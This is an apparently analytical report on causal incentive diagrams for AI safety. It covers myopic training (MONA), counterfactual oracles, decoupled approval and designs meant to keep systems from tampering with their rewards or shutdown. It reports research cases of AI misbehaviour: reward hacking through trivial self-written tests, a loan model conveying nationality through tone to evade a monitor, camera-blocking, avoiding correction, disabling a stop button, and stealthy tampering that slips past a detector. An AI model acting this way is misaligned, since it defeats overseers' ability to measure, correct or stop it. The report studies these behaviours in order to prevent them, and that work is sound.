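In the recommender used so far, a post changes the user's opinion before the user decides whether to click, so a one-step diagram is enough to show the incentive to influence opinion. Suppose instead that the user decides immediately whether to click, and the opinion changes afterwards. The click probability is still 0.4, plus 0.4 if the user's opinion is extreme and 0.1 if the post is calm. A polarising post still makes the opinion extreme with probability 0.6, compared with 0.1 for a calm post.

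In a one-step diagram of this version, no arrow leaves the user's later opinion, so the path criterion rules out an instrumental control incentive on it. A user who starts out moderate clicks on a calm post with probability 0.50 and on a polarising one with probability 0.40, so the system posts calm content.

An *unrolled diagram* repeats the variables once for each time step. Drawing a second step adds the path first post → later opinion → second click. The second post will be calm, because every kind of user clicks more on calm posts and there is no third click to prepare for. A calm first post then yields 0.50 + 0.54 = 1.04, while a polarising first post yields 0.40 + 0.74 = 1.14, losing 0.10 on the first click but gaining 0.20 on the second.

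Designers often give later rewards less weight. If the second click has weight g, a calm start is worth 0.50 + 0.54g and a polarising start is worth 0.40 + 0.74g, so the polarising start is worth more when g exceeds 0.5. A *myopic* system has g = 0 and maximises only its immediate reward.

Two steps are enough to reveal this incentive but not to show how strong it is. Suppose extreme opinions are permanent and each further step multiplies the weight by g again. With three steps, starting with polarising posts is the better strategy when g exceeds about 0.37, and with unlimited steps the threshold is about 0.34. A designer who studied the two-step diagram and set g to 0.4 would expect calm posts, but a system that ran for longer would polarise.

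Some incentives depend on much later events. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a system that expects to be able to tamper with its reward one day would already have reasons to avoid being shut down and to hide its intentions. A diagram that stops before tampering becomes possible leaves out the reward that would give the system those reasons. The argument depends on the assumptions that the system pursues the reward signal itself and plans that far ahead, which adding time steps to a diagram can't test.

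### Where one step ends

The order of events within a step matters as much as the number of steps.

| Order of events | Steps drawn | Calm start | Polarising start | Incentive on later opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion moves, then click | One | 0.54 | 0.64 | Possible |
| Click, then opinion moves | One | 0.50 | 0.40 | Ruled out |
| Click, then opinion moves | Two | 1.04 | 1.14 | Possible |

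The boundary between steps is often a modelling convention. If a step is a single post, the user's opinion may change only after the click, but if a step is a day of reading, the morning's posts can change it in time to affect the evening's clicks. Saying that a system optimises only one step ahead therefore gives little assurance of safety unless the model specifies what can happen within a step.

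Notation can hide the order too. In the diagrams that Everitt and colleagues use to study reward tampering, the action at time t affects the state at time t + 1, and the reward at time t depends on the state at time t, so the earliest reward an action can affect is the one at time t + 1. An analyst who took "immediate reward" to mean the reward with the same index as the action would find no incentives.

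### Several decisions, one criterion

An unrolled diagram usually has several decision nodes, but the path criterion covers only diagrams with one. The two workarounds for diagrams with several parties also work when one system decides repeatedly. The analyst can fix all the later policies, or treat the whole policy as a single decision.

In the two-step example, fixing the later policy does no harm, because a calm second post is best whatever the first post was. But a later policy often responds to the effects of the earlier action. Suppose the second post follows a fixed rule that sends polarising posts to moderate users and calm posts to extreme ones. A recommender with many steps ahead would learn this rule if extreme opinions were permanent. The diagram now contains the path first post → later opinion → second post → second click, so the system may have an incentive to use its first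 post to influence its own second post.

With this rule, a calm start earns 0.50 + 0.45 = 0.95 and a polarising start earns 0.40 + 0.70 = 1.10. If the system starts with a polarising post but its second post is the one that would have followed a calm start, the total is 1.05, using the earlier numbering of users from 1 to 10. The system's influence over its own later post therefore adds 0.05. The other 0.20 of the 0.25 gain on the second click comes directly from the changed opinion.

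The drawback of fixing the later policy is that the answer depends on which policy the analyst chooses. Starting with a polarising post is better when g exceeds 0.5 if the second post is always calm, but the threshold falls to 0.4 under the responsive rule. A system that is still learning would also revise the rule. If only two clicks count, always following up with a calm post earns 1.14 instead of 1.10.

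Treating the whole policy as one decision avoids this problem. A single node then sets the rule for both posts, and the later opinion lies on a path from that node to the second click. But as Everitt and colleagues point out in their blog post on incentives, the analyst can no longer tell which decision an incentive belongs to. In the example, the incentive belongs only to the choice of the first post, because the second post changes the user's opinion after the last click. An engineer with enough reviewers to check only one of the two posts could not tell from this diagram which one to check.

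The method also requires a single objective for all the decisions. It would misrepresent a system whose designers train each action on a separate reward, because adding those rewards into a single total would restore the long-term objective that the designers removed.

Everitt and colleagues report a complete graphical criterion for value of information that covers several decisions by one agent, provided the agent remembers enough. They list generalising the rest of the incentive analysis as future work.

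A path through the system's own later actions can also be harmless. Everitt and colleagues observe that if every path from a variable to the utility passes through one of the agent's own actions, the agent's only reason to influence the variable is to make it more informative. For example, if a user's profile affects clicks only through later posts, a recommender might open with a quiz to improve the profile. In the earlier example with loosely and firmly held opinions, the profile was worth 0.03 clicks, so the quiz would be worthwhile if it reduced clicks by less than that. The system would have an incentive to make the profile accurate, because its later posts would serve the same objective. If its later policy were frozen or had a different objective, the system might do better by distorting the profile.

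### Training each action on its own reward

*MONA*, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, is the method mentioned earlier that trains each action on its immediate reward and an approval score. Its rule is

$$\pi(s_i) = \operatorname{argmax}_\pi \big( r^I(s_i, \pi(s_i)) + r^A(s_i, \pi(s_i)) \big).$$

Here s_i is the state in which the system acts, and r^I is the immediate reward. The approval r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, made without seeing where the action leads. The system can still learn to take the first step of a long plan, but only if the overseer thinks that step is a good idea.

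Theorem 3.1 applies the path criterion with the later policies fixed. In the diagram for action a_i, the utility nodes are the immediate reward and the approval, and both depend on the state s_i that the action produces. No later state or reward leads to either utility node, so the theorem rules out control incentives on those later nodes. Under ordinary training, the path a_i → s_i → s_{i+1} → … → r_j reaches every later reward. The symbol s_i refers to the state before the action in the training rule, but to the state after it in the theorem.

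The result therefore depends on what happens within a step. If the user clicks before the opinion moves, training on the immediate click leads to calm posts. If the opinion moves first, the same training leads to polarising posts (0.64 against 0.54 for calm ones), unless the overseer's approval favours calm posts by more than 0.10. *MONA* calls this single-step reward hacking and doesn't claim to prevent it. The system may also gain from making an action look more promising to the overseer than it is.

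Very accurate approval can also be a problem. The paper proves that if the approval equals the future reward expected under the best possible policy, the method finds a policy that is optimal for the original long-term reward. This is desirable if the reward is right. But suppose the overseer of the click-first recommender bases approval on an accurate forecast of the second click. The approval adds 0.54 to a calm post and 0.74 to a polarising one, so the system chooses the polarising post, which totals 1.14 against 1.04 for the calm one. The diagram still has no path from the later opinion to the approval, as with the recommender that earned reward for predicted clicks. Protection has to come from overseers who approve only of plans they understand and endorse.

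### What happened in the experiments

The paper compares the two kinds of training in three settings, with the same rewards at each step for both. In the first, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming problem, then code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered, and Gemini earned reward for code that passed its own tests. The researchers told Gemini to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve.

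After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model had learned to write tests that incorrect code could pass. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA called Python's sorting function. Across ten runs of each method, the models trained with MONA earned less training reward but did better on held-out tests.

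In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct label, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

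The MONA model scored close to that limit. The ordinarily trained model exceeded it while rarely triggering the monitor, because its summaries described the same finances more harshly for English applicants than for Welsh ones. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not.

In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them. The ordinarily trained model still left nationality out and conveyed it through the tone of the summary. They suspect that the model tended not to mention nationality even before this training. The researchers could not have predicted this behaviour from a diagram of the rewards.

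The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid in which the system earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want the episode to end after one box, so a camera ends it when it detects a box going in. If the system first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both boxes into the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the original project's released data for neural networks.

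| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Pushes in one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

The approval in this comparison came from a policy that already did the task properly, so the overseer was close to perfect. In another test, *MONA* started from a policy that always blocked the camera, and the training removed that behaviour. The method therefore did more than keep the system from discovering that it could block the camera.

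One of the loan experiments shows why the system's own later actions matter. The researchers computed the approval for a summary by giving it to a frozen copy of the model and scoring the copy's loan decision. The trained model could no longer coordinate with its future self, but it learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to use nationality. When approval is computed this way, the diagram needs the path summary → frozen copy's decision → approval, which again allows an incentive on the later decision.

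### What short horizons cost

A system that optimises one step at a time will usually earn less of the reward its designers measure. *MONA* gives the example of Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts before it proved brilliant. Human overseers would probably not have approved it in advance. The paper proves that the method does at least as well as an expert if the overseers' approval reflects the results the expert would get from there on. However, the method may miss good strategies that no overseer anticipates. The paper advises against using it on the systems of its time (early 2025), for which monitoring and patching were still workable.

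Designers can compromise by counting rewards from the next M steps and using approval to account for later ones. In Camera Dropbox, longer horizons made the system better at the task, especially when the approval was noisy, but also more likely to block the camera. When blocking the camera required moving more boxes, a longer horizon was safe. Designers rarely know how many steps an undesired strategy needs, so they would have to err towards a short horizon.

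A shorter horizon isn't always safer or weaker. In a small problem from the paper, a system that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the best long-term path happens to begin with the best first step. A myopic system could similarly set up a multi-step trick by accident, without any incentive to do so.

In March 2026, Heath tested a more realistic overseer, replacing the ideal approval with classifiers that had learned to tell intended behaviour from camera-blocking. The best run showed no camera-blocking, but the system did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most configurations had only one run. Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so the absence of camera-blocking may come from too little training rather than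 good oversight. The experiment doesn't settle whether a learned overseer can be both safe and useful.

### Judging the future by the current reward function

Another approach keeps the long horizon and changes which reward function judges the future. When the reward function has its own node at each step, an ordinary system at time k maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t), where S_t is a future state and Θ_t is the reward function in force when that state arrives. It can therefore gain by changing Θ_t. *Current-reward-function optimisation* replaces this with

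$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\, \Theta_k),$$

so the system judges every future state, up to the last step m, by the reward function it has now. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite their own code.

The formula doesn't specify how the system expects to behave later. If its reward function changes, its later actions will serve the new one and may undo its earlier work. Everitt and colleagues distinguish systems that take this into account from systems that ignore it.

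A system that takes future changes to its reward function into account has an incentive to keep the function as it is, because doing so influences its own later action. The incentive follows the path action → next reward function → next action → later state → reward, where the reward is calculated with the current reward function. Everitt and colleagues draw the system at each time step as a separate agent, since each action may serve a different objective. A system that ignores future changes plans as though its current reward function will govern all its later actions. In the diagram of that plan, no path leads from the next reward function to any reward, so the system has no incentive to change or protect that function.

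The earlier grid world, with one diamond and two rocks, shows the difference. At the start, rocks earn +1 and diamonds −1. The table gives the reward at each step once the objects are in the goal area.

| System | What ends up in the goal area | Reward it observes | Reward by the starting function | Reward the designers intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Everything | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Current function, considers changes | Two rocks | 2 | 2 | −2 |
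| Current function, ignores changes | One diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The ordinary system behaves as before. The system that considers changes leaves the reward tiles alone but avoids the user, who would turn it into a diamond collector. By the designers' standard, its result is even worse than the ordinary system's. The system that ignores changes also plans to collect rocks but doesn't avoid the user, who corrects it, so it collects the diamond.

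This good result depends partly on the layout of the grid. A system with no incentive to avoid correction also has no incentive to seek it, so this one would keep collecting rocks if the user stood away from its route. *The Veto Variable* (2026) mentions a similar weakness in its summary of a 2016 paper by Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter. That paper found that self-modification was harmless for agents that judge the future by their current utility function, but that agents unaware of its effects were at risk because they were indifferent to modifying themselves.

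Both designs also rely on certain arrows being absent. The reward function must not affect the world directly. For example, if other parties can read it, a system might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. Rewards must depend only on the state, not on which reward function is in force at the time. For systems that consider changes to the reward function, that function must also carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise, such a system might provoke a correction to learn from the user's reaction.

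Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. A designer may make this choice unknowingly by picking a learning algorithm. They cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning, which values an action as if the best action will follow it, may ignore such changes by default, while some variants of SARSA, which uses the action the system actually takes next, may take them into account.

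Other designs plan for corrections without resisting them. One treats the user's feedback as evidence about a fixed intended reward. Every path from the feedback to the reward then passes through the system's actions, so under similar assumptions its only incentive regarding the feedback is to make it more informative. In the grid world, the system goes straight to the user. But it might also interrogate people against their will, and if its assumptions about how feedback relates to preferences are wrong, it may dismiss a correction it should have accepted.

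### Selection among short-sighted learners

The diagrams above include the system's decisions but not the process by which systems are selected. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that this process can restore a long-term incentive that myopic training had hidden. They used *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate.

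Their simplest test is a game that a learner plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more reward now but reduces the reward on the next move by 1. As with the polarising post, cooperating means giving up some reward now for more one step later. A learner that maximises only its immediate reward should defect, which is what the designers want in this test. Learners almost always defected when there was no outer selection loop. Adding the loop often led them to cooperate, especially in large populations with short intervals between selections.

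This happened even when the outer loop compared learners after every move, so a longer horizon can't be the whole explanation. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 on each move, while one that always defects earns −0.5, because the cooperator's latest reward already includes the benefit of its earlier cooperation. The click-first recommender works the same way if each post sets the opinion afresh. After the first post, a recommender that always polarises has a click rate of 0.64, compared with 0.54 for one that always posts calm content. Anyone who keeps the version with the higher current click rate will therefore keep the polarising one, although training on the immediate click would never produce it.

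Krueger and colleagues separated the two causes with further experiments. An outer loop that maximised total reward over an interval led to cooperation only when the interval was longer than one move. Q-learning with no outer loop and no weight on future rewards still cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The learner mostly repeats its last move, so most of its cooperative moves follow earlier cooperation, and it attributes the benefit of the previous move to the current one. Setting g to zero in the code therefore doesn't guarantee a myopic system.

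They also simulated a news recommender scored on how well it predicted clicks. Users grew more interested in the topics they saw and left if they disliked them. Selecting among 20 learners every ten steps made predictions more accurate but also made users' interests drift faster and further. The selected learners caused more drift than equally accurate ordinary learners only when accuracy was above 60%. The simulation had drift built in, so it shows that selection can amplify drift, but not how large the effect is on a real platform.

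As a remedy, the researchers moved learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's sacrifice benefited the next learner. This brought cooperation in the game close to its normal level, though cooperation remained as high as 20% in some small populations. The remedy did not work well in the news simulation.

An analyst can draw the selection process as a separate decision node, with the score used for selection as its utility. In the click-first recommender, this adds a path (choice of version → posts → later opinion → later clicks) that makes an incentive on opinion possible again. The same applies to models trained with MONA. In the programming experiment, the model that cheated earned more of the measured reward, so a developer who trained several versions and kept the highest scorer would tend to select for cheating. However, selection can only favour a long-term strategy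 that at least one version already follows to some degree.

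## Looking for arrows that were left out

An analyst who forgets to draw an arrow may conclude that a system has no incentive when it may have one, and nothing in the diagram will reveal the mistake. Analysts therefore benefit from knowing which missing arrows a conclusion depends on.

### What an added arrow can change

The rules below were derived for this report from the criteria that Everitt and colleagues prove in *Agent Incentives*. They apply to diagrams with a single decision and show which incentives a graph allows, not whether those incentives occur with particular numbers.

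Adding a causal arrow, meaning an arrow into a chance or utility node, can create a path from the decision through a variable X to a utility node but can't remove one. It can therefore make a control incentive on X possible but can never rule one out. In a diagram with one decision, adding an information link makes no difference, because a path that starts at the decision can't return to it without forming a cycle. In diagrams with several decisions, an information link into a later decision can matter.

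If the decision already affects X, adding an arrow from X to a utility node is enough to make a control incentive on X possible. If X already affects utility, an arrow from the decision to X is enough. If neither is true, it takes both arrows, because a single arrow would have to lead both into X and out of it, which would form a cycle.

For any variable that isn't upstream of the decision, two forgotten arrows are always enough to make a finding of "no incentive" wrong. Variables upstream of the decision, such as the user's original opinion in the recommender, are the exception. An arrow from the post to that opinion would form a cycle, so no added arrow can bring it under the system's control. This doesn't apply to later versions of an upstream variable. The user's profile after the post is a separate variable, and the post may well affect it.

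Adding an omitted arrow can change value of information and response incentives in either direction. Suppose a controller decides each day whether to water a lawn. It earns 1 if it waters on a dry day or stays off on a wet one, and half of all days are wet. A forecast is always right when the weather service's sensor works and always wrong when the sensor is faulty, which happens on one day in five. The value of knowing about the fault depends on what else the controller observes.

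| What the controller sees | Average score | Average score if it also knows about the fault | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The forecast | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| The forecast and the weather | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

When an information link lets the controller see the forecast, the fault becomes worth knowing about. If a second link lets the controller see the weather too, knowing about the fault is again worth nothing, and the forecast loses its own value of 0.3. The forecast's link becomes nonrequisite, and the graph no longer admits a response incentive on the forecast.

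Only adding information links can remove these incentives. Adding a causal arrow can create new paths for information but never blocks existing ones. At most, it can put a variable downstream of the decision, where value of information is no longer defined.

A diagram that leaves out an information link can show an incentive that designers want but the system lacks. Suppose a household robot receives instructions that reflect what its owner wants. The diagram admits a response incentive on the instructions. But if the robot can also learn exactly what she wants from her diary, it gains nothing from her instructions, and an optimal policy can ignore them. The same problem arises in the off-switch game when the robot is certain what the human wants.

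### Listing the arrows that would change the verdict

Based on these rules, an analyst can take each variable on which the diagram rules out a control incentive and list every absent arrow that would complete a path without forming a cycle.

- If the decision affects the variable, these arrows run from the variable, or anything it affects, to a utility node or anything that affects one.
- If the variable affects utility, they run from the decision, or anything it affects, to the variable or anything that affects it.
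- If neither is true, the analyst looks for pairs with one arrow of each kind.

For each missing arrow, the analyst then asks what physical fact rules it out. For example, one variable may be settled before the other can affect it, or a program may have no access to a value, but an assumption that nobody would do something doesn't count.

In the diagram of the recommender rewarded for predicted clicks, the post affects the user's later opinion, but that opinion doesn't affect the predicted clicks. The only missing arrow from the later opinion that could be added is the one to predicted clicks, because arrows to the original opinion, the profile or the post would form cycles. Leaving it out is correct if the prediction program gets all its data about the user before the user sees the post. If the program also uses what the user did afterwards, the arrow may belong in the diagram.

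An arrow on the list can represent a chain of causes that the analyst never drew, because marginalising out intermediate variables leaves an arrow between the remaining ones. The search can therefore find influence through routes the analyst didn't know about. It misses dependence between mechanisms, such as a click predictor that changes when engineers refit it, and hidden common causes, which can't create a control incentive but can affect value of information.

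### Forecasts that affect the outcome

Prediction systems are a good test because a single arrow can change the conclusion about their incentives. In their comparison of safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues draw a system that gives an answer and is rewarded according to how well the answer matches the state of the world. If the answer can't affect that state, the graph rules out a control incentive on the state. Adding an arrow from answer to state makes a *self-fulfilling prophecy* possible, where the system gives an answer that makes itself true. In their example, a trusted system predicts that a company's shares will soon be worthless, and the prediction leads to the company's bankruptcy.

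Suppose a system forecasts whether a bank will fail within a year and gets a reward of 1 if it is right. If nobody reads the forecast, the bank fails with probability 0.1, so the expected reward is 0.9 for forecasting survival and 0.1 for forecasting failure. If depositors read the forecast, the bank still fails with probability 0.1 after a forecast of survival, but a forecast of failure leads so many people to withdraw their money that the bank fails with probability 0.95. Forecasting failure then has the higher expected reward, 0.95 compared with 0.9, so the system forecasts failure.

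A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. Suppose a flood will damage a town with probability 0.8 if residents do nothing and 0.1 if they prepare, and they prepare only after a forecast of damage. That forecast is right with probability 0.1, while a forecast of no damage is right with probability 0.2. A system rewarded for accuracy will therefore forecast no damage. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want warnings that stop those risks from coming true.

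In ordinary supervised learning, developers train the system on outcomes that don't depend on its answers. According to Everitt and colleagues, such a system continues after deployment to answer as if its answers had no effect on the world, even if people act on them. A bank forecaster trained on old records would predict "survives". But if its developers keep training it on new outcomes, those outcomes may depend on the forecasts depositors read, and the arrow from forecast to outcome then becomes part of its training.

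### Scoring an answer as if nobody had read it

A *counterfactual oracle* earns reward for predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer. Everitt and colleagues draw it as a *twin network*, which contains two copies of the world with the same background causes. People read the answer in one copy, which represents the real world. The reward depends only on the other copy, where nobody reads it. The answer can still affect the real world, but the diagram has no path from there to the reward.

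In the bank example, "survives" now earns 0.9 and "fails" earns 0.1, whatever depositors would do after reading the forecast. In the flood example, a forecast of damage earns 0.8 and a forecast of no damage earns 0.2. The system therefore warns the town, residents prepare, and the actual probability of damage falls to 0.1.

Nobody can observe both the world where an answer is read and the same world where it isn't. Holtman explains that the original design, by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke, occasionally hides the answer from its users in an *erasure event*, which lets developers see what happens when nobody reads it. The forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes the same design in machine-learning terms. For instance, developers could hide one forecast in a hundred at random and train only on the hidden ones.

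The search finds three absent arrows that would create a control incentive on the outcome in either copy.

| Absent arrow | How it could be real | What would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast → unread outcome | An employee reads a hidden forecast and acts on it | The forecast stays sealed until the outcome is known |
| Outcome with readers → unread outcome | A run on the bank carries over into a later round with a hidden forecast | The rounds are separate enough that nothing carries over |
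| Outcome with readers → score | The scoring program also grades forecasts that people read | The program grades only hidden forecasts |

Developers can check the last arrow by inspecting the scoring code. The middle arrow is the hardest to rule out because people remember earlier forecasts.

When Everitt and colleagues discussed their paper on an online forum, one commenter disputed that counterfactual oracles remove the incentive. The commenter asked why the automated scoring system would be safe from manipulation and why anyone should think it measured the right quantity. Everitt and colleagues replied that their argument was valid only under the assumptions the commenter had identified.

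The search above would not find this problem, because the diagram already has an arrow from the forecast to the score. That arrow covers both accurate forecasts and text that exploits a bug in the scoring program. Giving the program's state its own node would separate the two, and the analyst could then ask what stops the forecast from affecting that state. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that a cyberattack by AI agents "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer".

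Forum users also pointed out that several oracles could undermine one another. Suppose two systems forecast whether the same bank will fail, and each forecast has an independent 1% chance of being hidden. When the first system's forecast is hidden, depositors can usually still read the second's. If the second always predicts failure, the bank then fails with probability 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 0.94. The first system therefore scores best by predicting failure too, and the same reasoning applies to the second. Both could also settle on predicting survival, but they would score only 0.90.

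Neither system can affect the outcome it is scored on, so by the path criterion, neither has a control incentive while the other's policy is fixed. Hiding both forecasts at the same time would solve the problem in this example, but the two developers would have to coordinate, and they may not know about each other.

### Separating an action from its own feedback

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, removed a different arrow. They studied systems that learn from a supervisor's approval of their actions. Normally, the supervisor judges the same action that the system takes. If the system tampers with the record of that judgement, it can raise its own score through the path action → next state → recorded approval.

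In *decoupled approval*, the system's policy picks two actions independently. The system carries out the first and asks the supervisor about the second, and training uses only the feedback on the second. The first action can still corrupt the record, but the choice of what to ask about no longer has an arrow to the state that corrupts the record.

Suppose a system can do its job, which earns an approval of 1, or press a hidden button, which earns 0 but adds 10 to the recorded approval. Under ordinary approval training, the recorded approval is 1 for the job and 10 for the button, so the system learns to press the button. Under decoupled approval, a system that presses the button half the time raises the approval recorded for either action by 5 on average, giving 6 for the job and 5 for the button. The job's average is 1 higher however often the system presses the button.

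Uesato and colleagues prove a general version of this result for policy gradients, a common learning method. If tampering adds the same amount to the feedback on every possible question, it doesn't change the average training update.

The proof assumes that there is no arrow from the question to the amount of corruption. Suppose instead that the button adds 10 only when the question is about the button. A system that presses it with probability p then records an average of 10p for the button and 1 for the job, so training favours the button if p is above 0.1. Uesato and colleagues call such actions *self-aggrandizing* and suspect that their method may still work if the system rarely chooses them. A recommender would be taking such an action if it made users fond of polarising posts, because this would raise their approval of those posts in particular.

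The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where the system collects apples. The distance between two blocks in that world encoded the feedback, so the system could tamper with the feedback by moving the blocks. In the main task, small apples were worth 1 and a large one behind a locked door was worth 10. Collecting the large apple ended the episode. A neural network trained on the true rewards acted as the supervisor.

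| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards, with no blocks in between | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning came without decoupling. The approval-trained systems were myopic, so they had no reason to seek out the blocks, but they tampered when they came across them. Decoupling reduced tampering further. The last system in the table had no incentive to tamper, so its 6% presumably reflects accidental contact with the blocks. These figures are averages over two training runs.

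The researchers also gave the standard system a penalty whenever a detector recognised tampering. The system learned to shift the blocks a little at a time and tampered in 84% of episodes. The penalty had removed the incentive for one way of tampering but left the path from action to recorded reward in place.

Even with the correct arrow removed, the learning algorithm affects how much the system tampers. Q-learning updates its estimates more often for some actions than for others, so decoupled approval needs a correction. Without it, tampering rose from 12% to 19%, although the diagram was the same. The researchers consider their assumption about corruption too strong for many real settings, including their own simulation. They also assume that the supervisor's judgements are accurate, which may be harder to achieve when people judge actions the system never carries out.

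### Arrows that designers leave out on purpose

An arrow can exist in the world but be missing from the model a system uses to plan. Holtman proposes designing systems this way and drawing two diagrams for each. The *learning world* is where the system acts and collects data. The *planning world* is a model that the designers build from those data and deliberately make inaccurate. The system finds the best action in the planning world and carries it out in the learning world.

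Suppose a factory system makes 10 paperclips a day for two days, but there is a 50% chance that someone will press its stop button after the first day. Disabling the button would reduce the first day's output by 2 paperclips. If the system plans accurately, it expects 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 15 paperclips from leaving the button alone and 8 + 10 = 18 from disabling it, so it disables the button. Now suppose the designers delete the arrow from the button to production in the planning world. The system then expects 20 paperclips from leaving the button alone and 18 from disabling it, so it leaves the button alone, even though the button still works in the real world.

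An analyst who forgot this arrow when drawing the accurate planner would produce the same diagram as one who correctly drew the modified planner. The diagram would rule out an incentive to control the button, but the accurate planner would disable the button. For every missing arrow, the analyst therefore needs to know whether the effect is absent from the world or only from the system's planning model. If only the planning model omits it, the effect can still do harm and needs to be checked separately.

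Deleting one arrow can leave other routes to the same behaviour. Holtman describes a paperclip-making system that threatens people to make them help with production. Its planning world includes people's reactions, so the system may predict that threats work better if it first blocks access to the stop button. In that planning world, the button matters because of how it affects people, even though pressing it wouldn't stop the system.

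In another of Holtman's designs, people can update the reward function through an input terminal, but the planning world uses only the current function. The system therefore gains nothing by controlling the terminal's signal, but it could still take the terminal apart and turn the metal into paperclips. Holtman suggests placing the terminal far from the factory and providing a cheaper supply of scrap metal nearby. To show both results, a diagram needs separate nodes for the signal and the physical terminal.

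Holtman also describes a counterfactual oracle whose planning world always shows people a blank screen. It needs no real erasure events, but its learning system must predict what happens after a blank screen without any examples of one. For example, a bank forecaster might have data only on depositors who had read its forecasts, so it might wrongly predict a run even when nobody reads the forecast. Holtman suggests learning from cases where people saw answers to other questions, since those answers told them as little about the question being asked as a blank screen would.

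### Arrows that are real but weak

Sometimes no physical fact rules out an arrow, but its effect is small. In the base recommender example, the recommender does better by polarising only if q is above 0.35, where q is the probability that a polarising post makes the user's opinion extreme.

At q = 0.2, the system posts calm content, but the formal incentive is still present. The calm post would earn 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.58 instead of 0.54 if the user held the opinion that a polarising post would produce. The incentive disappears only at q = 0.1, where both posts affect opinion equally.

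The strengths of the arrows along a path combine. If an extreme opinion adds s to the click chance, polarising pays when

$$s\,(q - 0.1) > 0.1.$$

With q = 0.6, s has to exceed 0.2 to change what the recommender posts. Engineers who find a leak in the predicted-clicks design can therefore aim to keep s below 0.2. For example, if information about the user's later opinion reaches the prediction program but adds only 0.05 to the predicted click chance, the recommender still posts calm content.

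Weak arrows matter most when the system's options are otherwise almost equally good. If the bonus for a calm post fell from 0.1 to 0.01, polarising would become the better choice as soon as q exceeded 0.125. A recommender choosing from thousands of posts will often have near-ties, so a small effect on opinion could determine what it shows. For each arrow the analyst can't rule out, it is therefore worth calculating how strong the arrow would have to be to change the system's choice.

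### What data can settle

*Causal discovery* methods try to learn causal relations from observational data, such as records of what users read and clicked. They can help an analyst check a diagram, but Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* that they often produce a class of graphs they can't tell apart rather than a single correct one. Stronger assumptions, for example about the form of the random noise, can determine the direction of more arrows, but every method needs some assumptions.

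Suppose users with extreme opinions click more. Opinion may affect clicks, clicks may affect opinion, or an interest in politics may affect both. The correlation alone can't distinguish these possibilities, but only the first gives a recommender rewarded for clicks a reason to influence opinion. Opinions are also hard to measure. In a personality study that Zheng and colleagues discuss, researchers analysed nearly 20,000 people's answers to 50 questions and found hidden variables behind the answers. Those variables might correspond to recognised personality traits, but they could also reflect how people tend to fill in questionnaires.

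Experiments can test for some missing arrows. Researchers can estimate how posts affect opinion by having a recommender assign posts at random and measuring users' opinions afterwards. Testing whether opinion affects clicks is harder, because they would need to change a user's opinion without changing anything else that affects clicks.

Erasure events, in which a forecast is hidden at random, directly test for self-fulfilling prophecies. In the bank example, 95% of banks fail after a forecast of failure is published, but 10% fail when the same forecast is hidden. The accuracy of published forecasts alone would not distinguish a system that predicts failures from one that causes them.

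A small effect is harder to detect. A conventional test with a 5% significance level and 80% power needs about 3,800 cases in each group to distinguish a failure rate of 12% from one of 10%. A test that finds no difference can put a limit on the arrow's strength but can't prove that the arrow is absent. In the bank example, a limit may be enough, because forecasting failure benefits the system only if the forecast raises the chance of failure above 0.9. The limit may become outdated if depositors come to trust the system more, because data from a time when they ignored the forecasts can't show how they would react once they believed them.

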